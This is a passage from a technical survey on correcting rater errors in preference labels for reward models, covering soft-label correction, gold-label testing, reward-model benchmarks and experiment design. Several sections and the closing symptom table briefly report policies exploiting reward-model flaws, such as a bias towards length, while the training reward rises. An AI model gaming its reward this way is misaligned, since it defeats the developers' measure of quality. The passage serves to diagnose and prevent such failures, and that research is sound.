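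When the error rate exceeds one half, most of the recorded labels are wrong, and giving them less weight still pushes training in the wrong direction, only less strongly. The exact likelihood, as used in FA-DPO, reverses such labels automatically. But reversed labels may still carry little information. Reversing labels with a 60 per cent error rate leaves an error rate of 40 per cent, and by the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule 1,000 of them carry as much information as 40 clean labels, or about 50 labels from experts who err 5 per cent of the time. Reversal is much more useful when the original error rate is 90 per cent, because the 1,000 reversed labels then carry as much information as 640 clean ones.

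Often a single rate per type is too crude, because raters err mainly in one direction. Suppose experts check 200 medical pairs, each with one fluent and one hesitant answer:

| | Raters chose the fluent answer | Raters chose the hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant answer correct | 90 | 60 |
| Fluent answer correct | 45 | 5 |

Raters were wrong 8 per cent of the time when they chose the hesitant answer and 67 per cent of the time when they chose the fluent one. The overall error rate of $95/200=47.5$ per cent combines these two rates, which makes the labels look almost random. For an unchecked pair, the developer doesn't know which answer is correct but does know which one the rater chose, so the separate rates are more useful than the overall rate.

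Reversing every vote for the fluent answer would cut the error rate from 47.5 to 25 per cent. Unfortunately, every label of this type would then favour the hesitant answer, and the reward model would learn that hesitation is always better. A softer correction replaces each label with a probability $t$ that the hesitant answer is correct, 0.92 or 0.67 depending on the rater's choice, and trains with

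$$-t\log\sigma(m)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the hesitant answer. If the model can't tell these pairs apart, it learns the average target of 0.75 and a margin of 1.10, which matches how often the hesitant answer is correct in the expert sample. The uncorrected labels would have given it −0.73.

Neither version lets the model learn which of the fluent answers are correct. That requires relabelling by experts who can check the dose. They should start with the votes for the fluent answer, which make up about two thirds of the labels in the table and contain nearly all the errors.

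The size of the sample limits how finely a developer can divide the data. In this example, 90 of 135 votes for the fluent answer were wrong, and the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 59 to 75 per cent, entirely above one half. If experts had checked only 20 such votes, with the same share wrong, the interval would have run from about 46 to 87 per cent. That range includes one half, so it would not justify reversing the labels. The experts also have to draw the sample at random within each type. If they check only the pairs that look suspicious, they will overestimate the error rate and reverse correct labels elsewhere.

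A gold sample can also strengthen the other methods. It shows directly which labels are wrong, so a developer can fit FA-DPO's weights $\omega$ to those cases before training the policy, which rules out the reversed solution. It can also provide the reliability $\rho$ for each kind of question, or show whether longer answers are better. On questions of taste, however, it would only replace the raters' preferences with the experts'.

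## Testing whether a correction worked

Gold labels are also the best way to check whether a correction helped. Most projects instead measure accuracy on labels held back from training. If the same raters gave those labels, the test contains the errors the correction was meant to remove.

### Why held-out labels mislead

Suppose a reward model orders a share $a$ of the test pairs correctly, and each test label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The model matches a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

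$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

If 20 per cent of the test labels are flipped at random ($\varepsilon=0.2$), a perfect model scores 80 per cent. Models with true accuracies of 90 and 85 per cent score 74 and 71 per cent. The random errors keep these two models in the right order but shrink the gap between them from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many test pairs.

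Errors that raters share can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose the test set has the same mix of errors as the earlier filtering example. Random errors flip 10 per cent of the labels on 900 ordinary pairs, while on 100 medicine pairs, 70 per cent of the labels favour the fluent but wrong answer. Both models are right on 90 per cent of the ordinary pairs. On the medicine pairs, the first model copies the raters' error and always picks the fluent answer, while the second, trained with a correction, picks the right dose 90 per cent of the time.

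| | Copies the raters | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 81% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the raters' labels | 81% | 77% |
| Estimate after adjusting for the 16% average error rate | 95% | 90% |

The last row shows the result of solving the formula for $a$. This estimate is correct for the corrected model, whose mistakes are unrelated to the raters', but it makes the other model look even better than the raw score did.

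### Gold labels and checkable answers

Few public datasets let you test a reward model against better labels than those it was trained on. MultiPref has expert and crowd labels on the same pairs. Jha looked for the same contrast in PRISM, but no two participants had rated the same item. Most projects will have to collect their own gold labels on pairs held out from training.

With a small gold set, only the pairs on which two models disagree help to choose between them. If the models disagree on 15 of 100 pairs and the corrected one is right on 10 of those, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time.

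The developer should also report accuracy for each type of pair. In the example above, the correction raised accuracy on the medicine pairs from 0 to 90 per cent, but overall accuracy rose by only 9 points. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces a benchmark with six separate tests for different dimensions of preference, and finds that reward models often do poorly at capturing several at once.

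In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present a test suite, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that uses five benchmarks with answers a program can check, including mathematics and coding problems. They collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts and measured how often a reward model scored a correct response above an incorrect one from the same language model. The best reward model averaged 69 per cent. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably favours longer answers, averaged 46 per cent overall and only 31 per cent on coding. Tests like this can therefore expose a bias towards length that would raise a reward model's score if it were tested against raters' labels.

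### Which tests predict a better policy

PPE was an early attempt to find out which tests that take little compute can predict whether a reward model will train a good policy. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a response at a randomly chosen rank as rejected. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's dataset, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users, who did not know which model had written which response.

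The final ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error. The best predictor of a policy's rating was its reward model's accuracy on individual pairs, measured on 16,038 earlier votes from the same site. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched people's ranking had almost no predictive value, probably because such rankings average away mistakes on individual pairs. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories generally predicted the policy's rating better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

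The reported correlation of 0.77 between test and outcome is uncertain. With nine models, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before picking the best. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but all nine models were strong performers on that benchmark, so their scores varied little.

Shared bias could also have raised the correlation, since Chatbot Arena users supplied both the test labels and the final votes. If these users like a certain style, a reward model that learned this preference does well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, but the correlations with the checkable tasks did not change.

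A larger study, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Programs or people verified many of the labels. But for factual questions, a label counted as correct if two language models agreed on it, so an error that both models make can remain in the labels.

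Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of responses chosen by best-of-16 sampling. Results were much less predictable when the researchers trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained on flipped labels | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
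| Nine from the same model family as the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from the same family, trained only on other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three from a different starting model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but above a score of about 50, a higher score no longer led to a better policy. The highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy because they were trained from a different starting model. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with PPE and two other benchmarks.

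A developer testing a correction should therefore start the corrected and uncorrected reward models from the same base model, preferably one related to the policy. If the two policies turn out equally good, the correction may still have worked, because both reward models could lie on the flat part of the curve. The nine tasks may also lack the kind of question the correction was meant to fix.

More recent cases confirm that reward models can have serious flaws that don't show up in benchmark scores. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their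 length much more stable. That paper also found that higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better policies, and that how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

Training a policy for every candidate reward model is expensive. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, also point out that one run may not be representative, and that a penalty such as the KL term can hide a reward model's flaws. They propose using the reward model to rank a fixed set of responses, then checking the quality of those it scores highest. Their measure, RETA, divides the average quality of the top share $\eta$ of responses by the average quality of all responses. If the top tenth averages 6.5 out of 10 and the full set averages 5, RETA is 1.3, while choosing at random gives 1. Averaging over a group is more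 stable than best-of-$N$ sampling, which judges the reward model by a single response per prompt. Labelling 256 responses to each of 100 prompts with GPT-4 cost $199. Any bias in GPT-4 counts as quality in this test, so a project correcting for such a bias would need different judges.

### Simulated errors and real ones

Most of the experiments in earlier sections added errors to existing labels, so researchers could count exactly how many errors a method corrected. The results apply to real data only if real errors resemble the added ones.

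Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make such tests more realistic for simulated robots. Their simulated rater compares two clips of $H$ steps and prefers the first with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r^1_t-r^2_t\big)\Big),$$

where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$, $\beta$ sets how consistently the rater follows them, and $\gamma$ sets how much early steps count. Changing one setting at a time gives six raters:

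| Rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with the probability above, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses the Oracle's answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Marks clips with similar rewards as equally good |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma=0.9$, so the last ten steps of a long clip get about 65 per cent of the weight |

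Two leading algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc raters, and label smoothing did not help. For a simulated four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip raters led to better results than the Oracle.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not behave like any one of these raters. Only the Myopic rater makes errors that don't average out with more labels, and none of the raters favours an irrelevant feature such as length. Each test also uses only one rater, so it can't show whether a method would identify the reliable people in a mixed group.

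A method can therefore do well on uniform flips because they are unusually easy to find. Many fall on clear pairs, where a wrong label contradicts a confident prediction. RIME, the filter from Cheng and colleagues, succeeded mainly on flips of this kind. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, retested it with errors that depended on the clips. In some settings, they flipped labels on pairs that looked alike or had the smallest predicted margins. Algorithms without any filter did better than RIME in most settings. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a loss-based filter could not separate wrong labels from correct ones on near-ties.

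Systematic errors are not always more harmful than random ones. On a walking task, label flips tied to the force in the robot's joints did less damage than uniform flips. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, systematically shifting graded labels left RewardBench accuracy between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent without added errors. Such a shift probably changes the size of preferences more than their direction, and changes in size have little effect on measured accuracy.

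When label errors change the direction of the learned weights, loss corrections may remove only part of the resulting error. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, whether a label was flipped depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The corrections reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.67 to between 0.53 and 0.56. But the error in their direction, which determines the ranking, stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. It was 0.59 for plain DPO and 0.15 for training on correct labels.

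Evidence on natural errors is scattered. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels for two robot-hand datasets contradicted the programmed reward 60 and 55 per cent of the time. If these were uniform flips, reversing every label would have improved the data. It seems more likely that people judged something the reward function did not measure. *DeDPO* (2026) compared a vision-language model's choices between images with human choices and found that the differences followed identifiable patterns. But when *LARP* (2025) repeated its data-filtering experiments with real human errors in 17 per cent of image labels, the results resembled those with uniform flips. This may not carry over to preference data, because naming the object in a small picture is simpler than comparing two essays.

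The most convincing test of a correction would be to train on ordinary raters' original labels and measure accuracy on verified labels for other pairs. Deliberately adding errors to labels is still useful for finding out why a method works or fails.

### What a fair comparison needs

The experiment should include several kinds of error: uniform flips, mistakes on close pairs, and errors tied to a feature such as length. It should also report the error rate that each simulation actually produced. In the paper by Li and colleagues, the stated rates run from 10 to 40 per cent, but the printed formula for force-related errors gives a flip probability that averages exactly one half over the two orders of the clips.

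Every method should train on the same data. For PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues flipped labels using one random seed, so all methods received the same wrong labels at each error rate. If a method removes pairs, an additional baseline should remove the same number at random. Model size and starting weights also have to match. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found that these two choices affected performance most.

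The uncorrected baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, and both should also be tested without added label errors. When Luo and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels in their language-model test, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 54.0 per cent and plain DPO 34.5 per cent, a gap of 19.5 points. PLC-DPO led by 3.8 points without added flips, so the other 15.7 points depend on them.

A method can raise the final score substantially without identifying which labels are wrong. At every error rate, PLC-DPO applied its correction to flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, reached a similar win rate and targeted flipped pairs more accurately. Even so, at most half of the labels it flagged in the language-model test were wrong, compared with 91 per cent in a simulation where only clear pairs had flipped labels. Researchers who test a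 method by adding label errors should therefore report the share of flagged labels that are wrong as well as the final score.

Small differences between methods take many training runs to establish. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, RW-DPO scored 55.1 and PLC-DPO 54.0, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 1.8 over three seeds. The standard error of that 1.1-point difference is about 2 points, so establishing it would take roughly 40 seeds per method.

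If a method is supposed to work without gold labels, it must not use them for tuning, even to decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examined methods for training text classifiers on cheap, noisy labels. Without clean validation data, none of them clearly improved on the noisy labels. With more than ten clean examples per class, simply training on those examples could beat the specialised methods on most datasets. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) makes this a standard baseline, and counts noisy labels as useful only if they clearly improve results over training on the clean validation set alone. A reward model has to learn many qualities at once, so it would probably need far more clean examples, but the baseline takes little work to run.

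### Matching symptoms to faults

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on the raters' held-out labels but not on gold labels | The model is learning errors that the raters share |
| Accuracy on the raters' labels is clearly above $1-\varepsilon$ | The raters' errors are predictable, or the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is too high |
| Margins grow but accuracy on gold labels stays low | The correction restored the size of the rewards but not their order |
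| Margins keep growing without limit | The assumed error rate is too high, or the model is memorising single labels |
| The gain is just as large without added errors | The benefit comes from errors in the original labels or from an unrelated effect of the method |
| The method handles uniform flips but fails when flips depend on length | It relies on a rule that the model learned from wrong labels |
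| Average accuracy rises but falls on one type of pair | The method is discarding or reversing correct labels of that type |
| In best-of-$N$ sampling, quality rises and then falls as $N$ grows | Some bad responses get very high scores |
| The training reward rises while independent tests of the policy get worse | The policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model, often a bias towards length |
| The reward model improves but the policy does not | Both versions were already good enough for the policy test, or the reward model and policy come from different base models |
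| The gain disappears without gold validation labels | The gold labels were responsible for the gain |
| The better method changes from seed to seed | The experiment has too few runs |
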